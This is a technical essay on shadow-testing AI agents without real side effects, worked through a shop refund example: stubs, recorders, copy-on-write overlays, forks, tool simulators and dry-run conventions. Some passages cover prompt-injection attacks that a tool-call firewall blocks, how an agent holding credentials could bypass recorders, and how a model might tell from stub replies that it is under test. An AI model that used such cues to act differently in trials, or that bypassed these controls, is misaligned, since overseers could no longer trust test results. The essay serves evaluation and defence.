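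A timeout is the worst of the four replies because it leaves open whether the refund went through, and a careful agent will check. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services where writes timed out. When the write had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models looked it up, and 0.5% of episodes ended with a duplicate. When the write was still on its way, they looked, found nothing and tried again, and 56% of episodes ended with a duplicate.

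In a shadow run, the recorder withholds the refund, so the candidate will never find it on the live order. A careful candidate therefore submits the $45 refund again, and the log contains two refunds. Retrying is the correct response to a request that never went through, but a reviewer who adds up the log would conclude that the candidate pays customers twice.

Idempotency keys can resolve some of these cases, because two entries with the same key would have led to one payment. When every service in Li's tests accepted keys, agents attached them in 98% of episodes. Whether agents reuse the right key can depend on small details of wording. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) showed three OpenAI models a timed-out request with its valid key, and some versions of the prompt added a second, useless key. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the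 useless key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". The other two models chose correctly every time. The wording was in the prompt and not in a tool's reply, but a neutral-looking phrase in a stub's reply could similarly put one candidate agent at a disadvantage against another.

Timeouts can also trigger software around the model. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a tool wrapper that handles unclear results before the model sees them. The wrapper checks whether the intended change has happened and, if not, repeats the call with the same key. If the shop's agent has such a wrapper and the recorder sits behind it, a fake timeout would make the wrapper search the live order, find no refund and call again. The log would then contain two refunds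 although the model asked for one.

A constant stub avoids retries because it reports success, or at least no failure. It is also the easiest stub to build and the kind small libraries usually provide. Katta's *agent-shadow-mode* presents one whose default reply contains the tool's name, its arguments and the label "shadow" set to true. A candidate that receives this reply has no refund number for its email, so it might leave the number out or make one up. The model can also see from the label that it is in a trial.

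Every stub should contain something, because an empty one can fail to block the write. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents, lets a team attach functions that run before each tool. According to Google Cloud, if such a function returns a dictionary (a set of named values), the framework skips the real tool and gives the dictionary to the model as the tool's result. An intent recorder needs no other mechanism. But ADK's *Types of Callbacks* explains that in Python an empty dictionary does not count as a result at this point, so the framework moves on to the next function in the list. A recorder that returned an empty dictionary for a blocked refund could therefore let the call continue towards the real tool.

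The most useful reply looks exactly like the real tool's confirmation. It has the right fields, repeats the amount the candidate requested, and includes an unused refund number. The recorder can build the number from the run and the step, as in "re_shadow_0412_2". If every refund had the same number, a candidate that refunded two broken items separately might mistake the second confirmation for a repeat of the first. The number must also not belong to a real refund, or a later lookup could return another customer's payment.

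With this reply the candidate can go on to write its email and close the ticket, so the team sees all three writes. Two problems remain. First, if the candidate reads the order again, it finds no refund and is in the same position as an agent whose write timed out. Fixing this takes an overlay, a private layer that holds the run's own writes and adds them to later reads. Second, the real provider refuses some refunds. A candidate that tries to refund $145 on a $120 order would get an error in service but a confirmation in the shadow run. The team can add rules that limit refunds to what is left of the price and reject expired cards and closed accounts, but it is then writing a simulator of the payment system.

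A team that mainly wants to know how much the candidate would refund can end the run at the first withheld write, which avoids the problem of the reply. The team learns nothing about the email, but everything in its log is based on real data.

### Recorders in use

Several developers have published recorders, and their own descriptions are the main source on how these work. The descriptions show what people build in practice, but none includes a test of whether a recorded run predicts live behaviour.

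Katta wrote his library after an agent that had worked well in a sandbox sent 140 emails in 12 minutes because its loop did not stop when it should have. Engineers using the library register each tool with an object called ShadowAgent and make every call through it. In shadow mode, the object logs the tool's name, its arguments and the time to a file, and returns a stub instead of running the tool. In live mode, it logs the call and runs the tool.

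He is frank about the limits, and four of them matter for the refund agent:

- The library does not work out what the real tool would have returned. An engineer can supply a function that produces better replies, but has to write it.
- It catches only calls that go through the registry. If some other part of the program calls the email function directly, the email goes out.
- It cannot split a tool that both reads and writes. If the shop's refund tool also returns the balance left on the order, the candidate loses that figure when the library blocks the refund.
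- It records tool calls and none of the model's inputs, outputs or reasoning, so the log shows what the candidate tried to do without showing why.

The library also returns a stub for every registered tool, including lookups. If an engineer registers the order lookup, the candidate gets a stub instead of the order and has no price to base a refund on. Katta suggests leaving lookups out of the registry for now and plans to add a mode that runs them for real.

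A second post, Katta's *Run Your Agent in Shadow Mode Before You Trust It With Production*, describes ShadowAgent somewhat differently. The engineer gives it a list of tools and gets back wrapped versions, with a default stub of None, Python's value for "nothing". ShadowAgent starts in live mode and blocks calls only after the program switches it to shadow mode. In the example, the program does this if a setting on the server is 1, so if somebody forgets the setting, the candidate starts with working tools. A recorder for a shadow run should instead block everything when the setting is missing.

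The Rust version, also named agent-shadow-mode, has the same design in about 200 lines. The agent's program gives the library the tool's name, its arguments, a placeholder and the real function. In shadow mode, the library records the call and returns the placeholder without running the function, as its tests confirm. The records stay in the agent's own memory until the program saves them. One command clears them, and saving overwrites any earlier file of the same name. This is good enough for a developer who wants to see what an agent does, but the agent's own program can alter the log.

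Katta proposes comparing the new agent's log with what the old agent actually did, and considers the new one ready if they match in 95% of cases. The comparison is sensible, but the threshold is hard to defend. At 100 requests a day, the shop would accept about five differences daily without knowing whether they were reworded emails or $450 refunds. Some differences may also be the old agent's mistakes.

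Katta would also like to add a riskier function, which would take the log of a shadow run and make the same calls for real. After a shadow run beside an incumbent, this would pay the customer a second time, because the incumbent would already have paid. It would also send the recorded email with the refund number that the stub had invented.

Shadow's *sandboxed replay* runs a new agent against recorded calls from an old one, and lets the team choose how to answer a call that isn't in the recording. It can raise an error, return a placeholder, use the reply from the most similar recorded call to the same tool, or pass the call to a function that the team supplies. The third option judges similarity by argument names, not values. If the old agent refunded $45 and the new agent asks to refund $54, the new agent could receive a confirmation for $45. ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* offers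 a simpler mode that intercepts all tool calls and returns a safe placeholder. That would include the order lookup, so the refund agent would lack the order data it needs to continue.

Macha's *Agent Simulations* describes a commercial customer-support product that runs an agent on a company's past tickets from the help-desk systems Zendesk and Freshdesk. Read-only tools work normally, so the agent can search the company's knowledge base and look up orders, but tools that write return a plausible canned response, and nothing reaches the ticket. The product stores each conversation, marks the calls it stubbed, and has an AI grader judge whether the agent followed its instructions. The design is close to the pseudocode above, except that it uses past tickets and does not run the agent beside an incumbent.

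Macha acknowledges a problem with replaying old tickets. The agent reads today's data, so if the company has refunded an order since the customer wrote in, the agent sees that refund and is tested on a finished case. The same can happen in a shadow run when the candidate starts after the incumbent. The product's lookups also use shared resources, because they count towards the connected services' limits.

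### How a firewall for tool calls differs

AEGIS, a firewall by Yuan and colleagues, intercepts calls at the same point as an intent recorder and comes with measurements that the shadow-mode libraries lack. It is meant to stop attacks, such as a customer message with hidden text that tricks the agent into deleting a database table. When the model produces a tool call, AEGIS pauses the agent, collects all the text in the arguments, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks. It then applies any rules the organisation has written. It allows low- and medium-risk calls, blocks those that break a rule, and holds high-risk ones until a person approves them.

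In the paper's tests, AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks, which were of known types. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries containing the word OR, which also appears in a common attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls on a local installation. The 48 attacks were a curated set, and even if they had been a random sample, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

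For a shadow run, the delay is the most useful of these figures, and it is short enough to make intercepting every call practical. A model usually takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so the refund case would last at least several seconds, and intercepting all four of its calls would add about a thirtieth of a second.

The blocking rate doesn't help here, because a firewall could block every attack and still allow every real write in a shadow run. The candidate's $45 refund contains an order number, an amount and a short reason. It matches none of the attack patterns, so AEGIS would most likely let it through, as a firewall should, unless the shop has written a rule about refunds. In a shadow run the same call must be blocked, because the incumbent is already making that refund correctly.

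Human approval does not solve the problem. AEGIS looks for personal details such as email addresses, so it might hold the candidate's message to the customer for review. The reviewer would find the message polite and accurate and click "Allow", and the customer would receive messages from both the candidate and the incumbent. If AEGIS blocks a call, the agent learns that somebody has rejected its request, which affects what it does next in the same way as an error reply from a recorder.

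AEGIS does not cover calls that the agent makes outside the software it monitors, and Katta's library misses calls outside its registry. A candidate can therefore bypass either one if it holds credentials that work without that software.

A team that uses a firewall in production should keep it in the shadow run and put the recorder behind it, as the last step before the real tools. The candidate then gets the same refusals from the firewall as it would in production, and the recorder withholds the writes that the firewall allows.

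## The view that writes should succeed in a copy or a simulation

Even a perfect stub reply leaves the live order unchanged, so a candidate that checks the order after its $45 refund still finds $120 refundable and may try to refund the customer again. In production, the order would show $75 left, and the same candidate would go on to the email.

Engineers who hold the fourth view want the order to show $75 in the shadow run too. They let the write succeed somewhere it affects nobody, which can be a private layer over the real data, a copy of the system, a harmless destination such as a payment test account, or a program that imitates the tool. The candidate's later steps then follow from its earlier ones, as they would in live use. However, somebody has to build this substitute and keep it accurate.

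### How an overlay works

When a run changes a record, its private overlay stores a changed copy and the original stays as it was. When the run reads a record, it gets the overlay's copy if one exists and the original otherwise. Engineers call this copy-on-write. For a deletion, the overlay stores a marker, so later reads treat the record as gone although the original still exists.

With an overlay, the refund case can go like this:

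1. The candidate reads the order. The overlay is empty, so it gets the original, with $120 paid and nothing refunded.
2. It refunds $45, and the overlay stores a copy of the order with $45 refunded.
3. It reads the order again and gets the copy, with $75 left to refund.
4. If it now asks for another $100, the shop's refund check compares the request with the copy and refuses it, as it would in service.
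5. When the run ends, the team saves the overlay's contents for review and deletes the overlay.

Searches take more work than single lookups. If the candidate closes a ticket and then asks for the customer's open tickets, the result has to combine both layers and leave out the ticket it closed. Roy and Hölzel (2026), in *Copy-on-Write Scoring*, have the database do the merging. Their library works with PostgreSQL, a widely used database system. For a table named "orders", it takes four steps:

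- It renames the table "orders_base".
- It creates a table named "orders_changes" with the same columns and four more, for the session, the operation, the time and a deletion mark.
- It creates a view, which is a stored query that programs can use like a table, and gives it the old name "orders". The view merges the two tables and lets a changed row replace the original.
- It attaches triggers to the view. A trigger is a small program that the database runs automatically when a certain event occurs, and these ones send every write to "orders_changes".

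The shop's software still queries "orders" and needs few changes. Roy and Hölzel added the mechanism to Plane, an open-source project-management program, using about 250 lines of code for the core. Each session has its own changes, so two candidates can work on the same ticket without interfering with each other.

The overlay also leaves a precise record of what a run changed. Roy and Hölzel had five models carry out 20 tasks in Plane and compared each session with a reference session for the same task. Part of the score counts rows:

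structural score = matched / (matched + missing + extra)

A row is matched if both sessions changed it, missing if only the reference session did, and extra if only the agent did. In one task that took the reference session five write operations, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed 47 extra rows. Such changes are easy to overlook without an overlay, because an agent can do what the prompt asked and also alter unrelated data.

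In a shadow run, the incumbent's real writes can serve as the reference. Suppose the incumbent changed three rows, for the order, the refund and the ticket, and the candidate changed those three and the customer's address. The candidate scores 3/4. A refund of $54 instead of $45 would not lower this score, so the library has a second score that compares the values in matched rows. Neither score distinguishes a mistake from a reasonable alternative. A candidate that sent a replacement item instead of a refund would score badly on both, and Roy and Hölzel acknowledge that their method treats such differences as failures.

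Installing this overlay on a live system is risky for a trial that is supposed to affect nobody, because the overlay renames the tables that the shop runs on. Roy and Hölzel ran their experiment on a Plane workspace filled with sample data, although they also report adding the mechanism to a commercial application in production. Their integration has a list of tables that the overlay doesn't cover, so writes to those tables would be real. It also recognises an agent's requests by labels attached to them, so a request that lost its labels would presumably be treated as an ordinary user's and change the original data. The integration includes a command that commits a session's changes to the real tables. A shadow run never needs that command, so the team should remove it.

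Coding agents need the same thing for files. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes a system where parallel branches of an agent's work share every file that none of them has changed. The first time a branch writes to a file, the system makes a copy for that branch and sends its later reads and writes there. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) presents BranchFS, a file system that creates a branch in constant time, regardless of the workspace's size. Both systems let an agent try several approaches and keep the best one. In a shadow run, the team would discard every branch.

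### What the overlay leaves out

In a live system, one write often sets off others. The shop's database may have a trigger that takes back loyalty points when a refund appears. If the overlay sends the refund to a separate table, this trigger may never run, and the candidate still sees the points on the account. Roy and Hölzel leave complex triggers to future work, including cascades, in which deleting an order also deletes its list of items.

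The value of a computed field depends on where it is computed. If the shop calculates the refundable balance by subtracting refunds from the price, and reads both numbers through the overlay, the candidate gets $75. If the balance comes from the payment provider, the overlay doesn't affect it and the candidate still gets $120.

The team can also put the overlay in the intent recorder, above the shop's software instead of beneath it. None of the shop's code then runs on the candidate's writes, so an engineer has to specify the effect of each tool. For example, a refund raises the refunded amount by the same sum, and closing a ticket sets its status to "closed". This is quick for four tools, but for forty it amounts to rewriting much of the shop's back-office software, and any mistake in the rewrite will look like the candidate's behaviour.

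Notifications cause two problems. First, payment providers often confirm a refund later by sending the shop's server a message that moves the order from "refund pending" to "refunded". The provider sends no such message for a refund that exists only in an overlay, so a candidate that waits for the final status will wait until the run times out. Second, the shop's software may email a customer whenever a ticket closes. If the team runs that software on top of a database overlay, the ticket closes only in the overlay, but the customer gets a real email.

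A database overlay can hold back only writes to the database. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a system for running an agent's likely next steps in advance, and its way of handling side effects also suits shadow runs. The system keeps writes in a private overlay until it commits them, and it blocks effects it cannot defer, such as network messages.

### The incumbent's real writes

The original records beneath the overlay change during the run, because the incumbent is working on the same ticket. Suppose both agents start at 09:14:00 and the incumbent issues its real refund at 09:14:20. If the candidate first reads the order after that, it will find the order already refunded, with or without an overlay.

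The overlay also misleads a faster candidate. Suppose the candidate refunds $45 in its overlay at 09:14:10, then requests the order and the order's refund list at 09:14:30. The order comes from the overlay and shows $75 left, but the list merges both layers and shows $90 in refunds, $45 from the candidate and $45 from the incumbent. A real customer's account would never show this mismatch. A careful candidate would stop and report a double payment, and a reviewer might count that against it.

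The remedy is a snapshot, a fixed copy of the data taken when the run starts, before either agent has written anything. The candidate reads from the overlay first and then from the snapshot, never from the live data. Both agents then begin with the same open case, even if the candidate starts an hour later.

However, a snapshot excludes more than the incumbent's refund. If the customer writes at 09:16 that a second item is broken too, the candidate should probably receive that message, as it would in service. The team therefore has to decide which later events to pass on. It could pass on the customer's actions and block the incumbent's, but the two are hard to separate in a conversation. A customer message that says "thanks for the $45" would make no sense to a candidate that had offered a replacement.

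The shop also cannot take a snapshot of the payment provider's records. But when the ticket arrives, it can save the records likely to be relevant to the case, such as the order, the customer and the payment. If the candidate requests anything else, the recorder can fetch it live and note the version, so a reviewer knows which answers may reflect later changes.

The same problem is harder for desktop agents, since a person may be using the same files and windows. *TClone* (2026) describes a way to fork a live desktop workspace for an agent while the user continues to work, and then merge the two versions in a controlled way. A shadow run needs only the fork, because the candidate's changes don't need to be kept.

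### Sinks and disposable copies

The refund and the email go to other companies, where the shop cannot install an overlay. For these the team can use a sink, a real destination that accepts the write and takes it no further. For systems the shop does control, it can make an entire copy and throw it away afterwards. Each option leaves something out and has connections that the team must cut first:

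| Destination | What it reproduces | What it leaves out | What to cut or redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail catcher | Acceptance of the message, with its full text and recipients | Bounced messages, spam filters, replies | Any forwarding to real addresses |
| Payment test account | The provider's checks and the form of its replies | The shop's real payments, some refusals by banks | Notices from the test account to the shop's live server |
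| Database fork | All the data at one moment, with the database's own rules | Later changes, anything outside the database | Scheduled jobs, queued messages, stored passwords for live services |
| Disposable file system | Files, and the programs that work on them | Remote services | Network access, folders shared with other machines |

A mail catcher is a mail server that accepts messages and shows them to the team instead of delivering them. It catches mistakes that a log of tool calls can miss. For example, if the shop's software fails to insert the customer's name into a template after the tool call, the log contains only the candidate's text, while the catcher has the finished email with "Dear {first_name}" at the top. But the catcher accepts everything, including mail to an address that no longer exists.

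A payment test account runs on the provider's own software with pretend money. It is more faithful than a stub because the provider's code checks the amount, the currency and the payment reference. But the account normally contains none of the shop's real payments, so a request to refund payment pay_7Q4 fails. The team has to create a $120 test payment first and have the recorder swap the real and test references in requests and responses. The $45 refund then succeeds, and a further refund of $100 fails because only $75 is left to refund. If the test account is set to send its notices to the live server, the shop may mark the real order as refunded.

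Tiger Data's *Best practices for AI agents* recommends pointing agents at a fork or a read replica instead of the production database. A fork is an isolated, writable copy that the team uses for experiments and then discards. A read replica is a copy for lookups that normally keeps updating from production. The fork is better for a shadow run because it works as both a snapshot and an overlay. It also keeps the database's own triggers, so they still deduct the loyalty points from the account.

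A fork can be dangerous for the same reason. Suppose the ticket system keeps unsent emails in a database table and has a program that checks the table every minute. If the team starts a complete copy of the ticket system on the fork, the copied program finds the copied emails and sends them a second time, even if the candidate has done nothing wrong or has not started. Before starting the copy, the team should switch off such programs in it, empty its queues and replace its stored passwords for outside services with invalid ones.

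Each fork also uses storage and computing power, and Tiger Data warns that creating forks adds to the bill. A shop with 100 tickets a day might save money by making one fork every morning and sharing it among all the runs. But an order placed at noon would be missing from the copy when the customer complains about it at three. Roy and Hölzel similarly complain that replicas of whole applications are expensive to produce and soon differ from the live version. One practical compromise is to make a fork every hour or so and give each run its own overlay.

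Disposable file systems matter mainly for coding agents. Shadow, the replay tool, has a sandbox that runs a team's real tool functions while blocking network connections and new processes. It redirects files opened for writing to a temporary folder but lets the tools open files for reading as usual. As described, the sandbox differs from an overlay because it doesn't direct later reads to the changed copy. An agent that edits a settings file and reopens it to check the edit could therefore get the old version. The documentation also warns that the sandbox is "not a security boundary", so a team should not rely on it to contain a tool that works around the blocked functions.

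### Writing for real and undoing it later

A different way to let writes succeed is to make them for real and reverse them afterwards. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this in *GoEX*, where they argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an agent's action than to check the action in advance. Their system uses "undo" to reverse an action where possible, for instance by deleting a Slack message the agent sent or restoring a deleted email from a saved copy. Where undo is impossible, it uses "damage confinement" to limit what the agent may do. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to their bank account.

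Companies now sell tools that undo an agent's writes. According to IT Brew, Rubrik released a "rewind" feature in August 2025 that uses snapshots to reverse an agent's unwanted changes to files, databases, configurations and code. This is valuable in production, where the organisation wants the agent to act and only some of its actions are mistakes. In a shadow run, the team wants none of the candidate's writes, so it would have to reverse every one before anyone noticed.

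A candidate might issue a real refund of $45 at 09:14. At 09:15 the incumbent reads the order, finds the refund and tells the customer that the money is on its way. At 09:20 the team reverses the refund, if the provider allows it. The order now looks as it did at the start, but the customer has not received the promised money. The incumbent would have issued the refund itself if it had not found the candidate's.

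Restoring a snapshot of the whole database would make things worse, because it would also erase the incumbent's real work on other tickets since 09:14. Reversing only the candidate's changes avoids this, but it can't undo decisions that people or programs have already made based on those changes. Patil and colleagues wrote of agents in general that feedback on an action often comes late, when other changes may already depend on that action.

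*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) combines the two approaches. It recommends making an agent's effects visible and reversible in the systems it writes to, and putting a gate in front of irreversible effects. In shadow runs, undo belongs inside the copy, where a team can let the candidate do something drastic, inspect the damage and restore the copy for the next run.

### From recorded responses to simulated ones

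Some tools have no test account, and the team cannot copy the systems of the company that runs them. The team can still imitate the tools' responses. The simplest way is to replay real responses, which in a shadow run are available in the incumbent's log.

Shadow's replay engine stores each recorded response under the tool's name and a fingerprint of the arguments, and returns it if the candidate makes the same call. This works well for the order lookup, where both agents send only the order number, but badly for the email, because two agents will hardly ever write the same text. Even the refund call can fail to match, if the incumbent gave the reason as "item arrived broken" and the candidate wrote "damaged on arrival". The team can get more matches by leaving free text out of the comparison. Repeated calls need another rule, since looking up the same order gives different results before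 and after the refund.

For calls with no recording, Shadow offers the four policies mentioned earlier, and each suits a different purpose:

- Failing the run is the default. It makes sense for an automated check of a small software update, where any new call is a warning sign. In a shadow run, new calls are often what the team wants to study.
- A stub keeps the run going, with the weaknesses of any stub.
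- The nearest match gives realistic detail and is reasonably safe for lookups with slightly different search words. For a write, it can confirm something the candidate didn't ask for.
- Delegation passes the call to a function of the team's choice, which can look it up in an overlay, send it to a sink or have a simulator make up a response.

Delegation is usually the best of these for a shadow run, because the team can choose a destination for each tool.

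A tool simulator is a program, often a language model, that produces the response a tool would probably have given. In ToolEmu (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues used a language model to simulate an agent's tools, so that they could look for risky behaviour without building real tools or putting real ones at risk.

Current versions of this approach do more to track what earlier calls have changed. Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator* presents a simulator that intercepts an agent's calls and has a language model answer them. It argues that fixed responses fail as soon as one call should affect the next, as when an agent books a flight and then checks the booking. The model is given a plain-language description of the starting situation, such as which flights are available, a shared state for tools that use the same underlying system, so that a lookup can reflect an earlier write, and a schema that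 the response has to fit. The shop could describe the starting situation as "order A-2291, $120 paid, nothing refunded" and link the refund tool to the order lookup.

This account comes from the makers and includes no measurement of how often the simulated responses are right. In their example code, the state contains the opening description and a list of previous calls. A model with only this information has to work out the $75 again each time the agent asks for it.

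*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this kind of bookkeeping. Seven models were given 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. For each call, a model received the current data and the tool's code and had to predict the tool's response and every change to the data. When a call changed nothing, the models almost always predicted that correctly. When it changed one item, they got the new data right in 36% to 72% of cases, depending on the model. With five changes, no model got the new data right in more than 4% of cases.

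The models were much better at writing responses than at updating the data. On calls that changed three to six items, GLM-5 gave exactly the right response 81.5% of the time but the right new data only 14% of the time. The models tended to miss side effects, such as a total that should have changed along with the main record. For the shop, a simulator could return a correct refund confirmation and then, two calls later, describe the order as if the full $120 were still refundable. This is the same problem the stub had, but it would appear only in some runs, which makes it harder to notice.

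Part of the result comes from strict scoring. A wrong timestamp counts as wrong data, although no model could predict the exact time without running the code, and the error would rarely matter in a shadow run. The models also ran without extended reasoning, and newer ones may do better. Even so, a refund can easily change five items (the order, the refund record, the payment, the ticket and the loyalty points), and ordinary code can update all five without error.

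Two other systems reduce the bookkeeping that a language model has to do. *Gecko* (2026) gives its response generator a compact record of what earlier calls have done. In an indirect test, a language model judged whether agents had completed their tasks, using runs with real tools and runs with simulated ones. It recognised 96.7% of the successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools, and 87.5% of the failures in both cases. A team using the simulated tools would therefore wrongly mark about five more of every 100 successful runs as failures.

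*MCP-Persona* (2026) goes further and writes the simulated tools as code. The researchers compared 14 simulated tools for Lark, a workplace app, with 50 recorded interactions, half successful and half failed. Before each comparison, they rebuilt the data as it was when the real interaction began, because even a good simulator would fail if a user's record were missing. On two measures of text similarity, the coded tools scored roughly three times as high as a baseline that tended to return generic error messages.

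*Agent-Diff* (2026) applies a similar idea to testing. It runs agents in a sandbox with the interfaces of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and judges them by whether the data changed as expected. The reliability of that judgement depends on how accurately the simulator tracks the data, so a simulator that only produces convincing responses would not be enough.

### OpenAI's tool simulator

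The most thorough published test of realism is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and have a new model continue from there. This is fairly simple for ordinary chats but harder for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because one task can involve hundreds of calls that read and change files, run programs and contact other services.

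OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls rerunning an agent's work with real tool access "both challenging and potentially dangerous". A new model with access to live systems might leak data or cause damage during the test meant to reveal such behaviour. Simple placeholders would not work either, because a coding agent reads the output of each command before choosing the next. OpenAI therefore had another language model answer the tool calls.

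They used about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI's own employees, drawn from those for which they had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 was the new model, and GPT-5.4 also served as the simulator. They gave the simulator four aids:

- The original run. If the new model makes a call that the old one made, the simulator can return the same response, and it can adapt the response for a similar call. It can also reproduce the original run's failures, such as a service that was briefly unavailable. This matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
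- The code as it stood at the time, in a container, which is an isolated environment for running programs. If a command needs no network or other outside data, the simulator can run it there and return the real output.
- A searchable database of calls and responses from other conversations, which shows what a particular tool's responses usually look like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a call would probably have returned.

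With these aids, the simulator runs real commands on a copy of the files, reads from real services, and makes up a response only when it can do neither.

The researchers tested the realism with another program based on GPT-5.4, which they called a differentiator. It received the shared beginning of a conversation and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It mistakenly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

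The paper reports that each aid improved realism on its own and that the benefits appeared to add up. It gives exact rates only for the simulator with none of the aids and with all of them, so a team that can add only one has no number in the text to guide its choice.

A result this close to chance is impressive, especially because the two continuations came from different models, which gave the differentiator another possible clue. But the researchers had tuned the simulator and the differentiator against each other, alternately improving their instructions over eight rounds. The simulator was therefore tuned to get past this particular differentiator, and a different model or an experienced engineer might still find signs that the differentiator missed.

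An average of 49.5% can also hide differences between runs. Williams and colleagues say that the original run helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path from the old one. Those runs matter most to a team deciding whether to replace its agent. The test also doesn't measure whether the responses were correct. A list of files can look real but omit the file that the agent created a minute earlier. The container guards against this for local files, but not for changes to outside services. OpenAI traced most of its largest forecasting errors for ordinary chats to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

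OpenAI's method is also not strictly a shadow run, because it reruns past work offline instead of following live requests. This means no incumbent is changing the data at the same time, but the inputs are older, and the method works only where someone has kept the data as it was. OpenAI could return to an earlier version of its code because programmers routinely save versions, but few shops keep a snapshot of the order for every complaint.

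The shop can use the best part of the design by running the candidate later. It saves a snapshot when the ticket arrives, lets the incumbent finish, and starts the candidate an hour later. The delay does no harm because no customer is waiting for the candidate's answer, and the incumbent's log can then serve as the original run. The simulator should use that log only as a guide to the form of its responses, or it may confirm the incumbent's refund instead of the candidate's. An overlay should hold the order's balance, and the language model should fill in only what neither the snapshot nor ordinary code can supply.

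## Which calls have consequences

An intent recorder passes reads to live systems and holds back writes. A snapshot or a simulator also needs live lookups for anything it doesn't contain. Somebody therefore has to sort the candidate's tools into reads and writes, and labeling a write as a read can let a real write through.

Builders of recorders, including Macha and Katta, tend to favour live lookups because the candidate needs real data. The counterargument is that many lookups also change something. A lookup can cost money, mark a message as read or send a customer's words to another company.

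The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a change. A useful test is whether any person or program would act differently because the call happened. This is more useful than counting every change literally, which would rule out live data in shadow runs, since even reading an order adds a line to the order system's access log. That extra line usually has no consequences, but it does if a security program watches the log and locks accounts that suddenly look up twice as many orders.

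### The web's rule for safe requests

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and many tools use to communicate with servers, separates reads from writes by giving every request a method, such as GET for fetching something or DELETE for removing it. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* explains that GET, HEAD and OPTIONS are "safe", meaning that they are read-only in intent. The current standard, RFC 9110, replaced an earlier series of standards in June 2022, according to IPFYI's *RFC 9110*. thoughtbot's *HTTP safety doesn't happen by accident* quotes the earlier series, which defines a method as safe if "the client does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server.

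The definition concerns only what the client asks for, so the server may still log the request, keep statistics or even do something harmful. Under the standard, the client just isn't accountable for those effects. When somebody clicks an online advertisement, for example, the browser normally sends a GET request, and the advertising network may charge the advertiser for the click.

This rule makes sense for a browser, which has no information about what a stranger's server does. Kyle Rose gave that as the likely reason for the rule in a 2017 message to the group that maintains HTTP, and contrasted it with a case where the server has, or could have, information about what a request will do. A shop running a trial often has that information for its own order system, because its engineers can read the code to find out what a lookup changes, but they have only the documentation for the payment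 provider.

Sorting calls by method also blocks some harmless ones. Many services accept long searches as POST requests because they can be too long for a web address, so a recorder that withheld every POST would block those searches too. The IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft standard, proposes a separate method for queries whose details are in the body of the request. If services adopt it, a recorder could recognise such searches by their method, but until then an engineer has to list them.

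### Dry runs in Kubernetes

Users of Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, make changes by sending requests to a central server. They can mark a request as a dry run to see what it would do. Under *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for this feature, the server runs its usual checks and adjustments but doesn't save the result, and it returns a response as close as possible to the normal one. For example, a dry run that tries to create something that already exists gets the usual error.

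Some of Kubernetes' built-in checks have side effects. The component that enforces quotas, for instance, adjusts the available quota while checking a request. The designers therefore planned to go through all the built-in checks and alter the ones with side effects.

A Kubernetes server can call webhooks, which are programs that an organisation attaches to the server to approve or modify requests. A webhook might also have side effects, such as updating a separate inventory each time it runs. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* says that each webhook must be given one of two values. "None" means that calling the webhook has no side effects. "NoneOnDryRun" means that it may have side effects in normal use but suppresses them when the request is marked as a dry run. If a dry run would call a webhook that has neither value, the server doesn't call it and the dry run fails. Red Hat notes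 that older webhooks could also have the values "Some" or "Unknown", neither of which rules out side effects.

Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) adds that these extensions aren't supposed to have side effects on each request. The server still requires an explicit declaration, whereas HTTP relies on the client's expectation.

Blocking every call that isn't declared free of side effects can also block harmless ones. In *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, a forum discussion about software for running the Elasticsearch search engine on Kubernetes, a user reports that the server refused a dry run because the side effects of all nine of the software's validation webhooks were listed as "Unknown". These webhooks check settings and may well have had no side effects, in which case a missing label blocked a harmless test.

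The shop could ask each tool's owner for the same declaration. "NoneOnDryRun" would suit a refund tool with a check-only mode. The recorder would mark the candidate's call as a dry run and send it to the tool, which would compare the amount with the order and stop before paying. A candidate that requested a $145 refund on a $120 order would then get the real error, which an ordinary stub can't supply.

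A tool's author may declare its side effects incorrectly, and a false "None" lets a real side effect happen during the shadow run. The mark that identifies a call as part of a shadow run also has to reach every program the tool calls. If the refund tool respects the mark but calls a loyalty program that ignores it, the customer loses points for a refund that was never made.

### Lookups that affect somebody

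If the shop pays an outside company 20 cents to check an address, a candidate that checks every address at 100 requests a day adds $20 to the daily bill, which the shop may accept. If the shop also sells on credit, a repeated credit check is worse, because some credit checks leave an entry on the customer's file that other lenders can see and that can lower the customer's score. The shop can avoid most repeated checks by giving the candidate the incumbent's result whenever both request the same check.

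Locks are harder to notice because they appear in neither the bill nor the data. A program that is going to change a record often locks it while reading, so that nothing else can change it first. In many databases, it does this by adding "FOR UPDATE" to the end of an ordinary read. If the candidate's order lookup takes such a lock and keeps it until the refund, the incumbent's real refund has to wait while the candidate's model runs. The recorder then prolongs the wait by blocking the candidate's refund, which would have released the lock. Reading from a snapshot avoids this.

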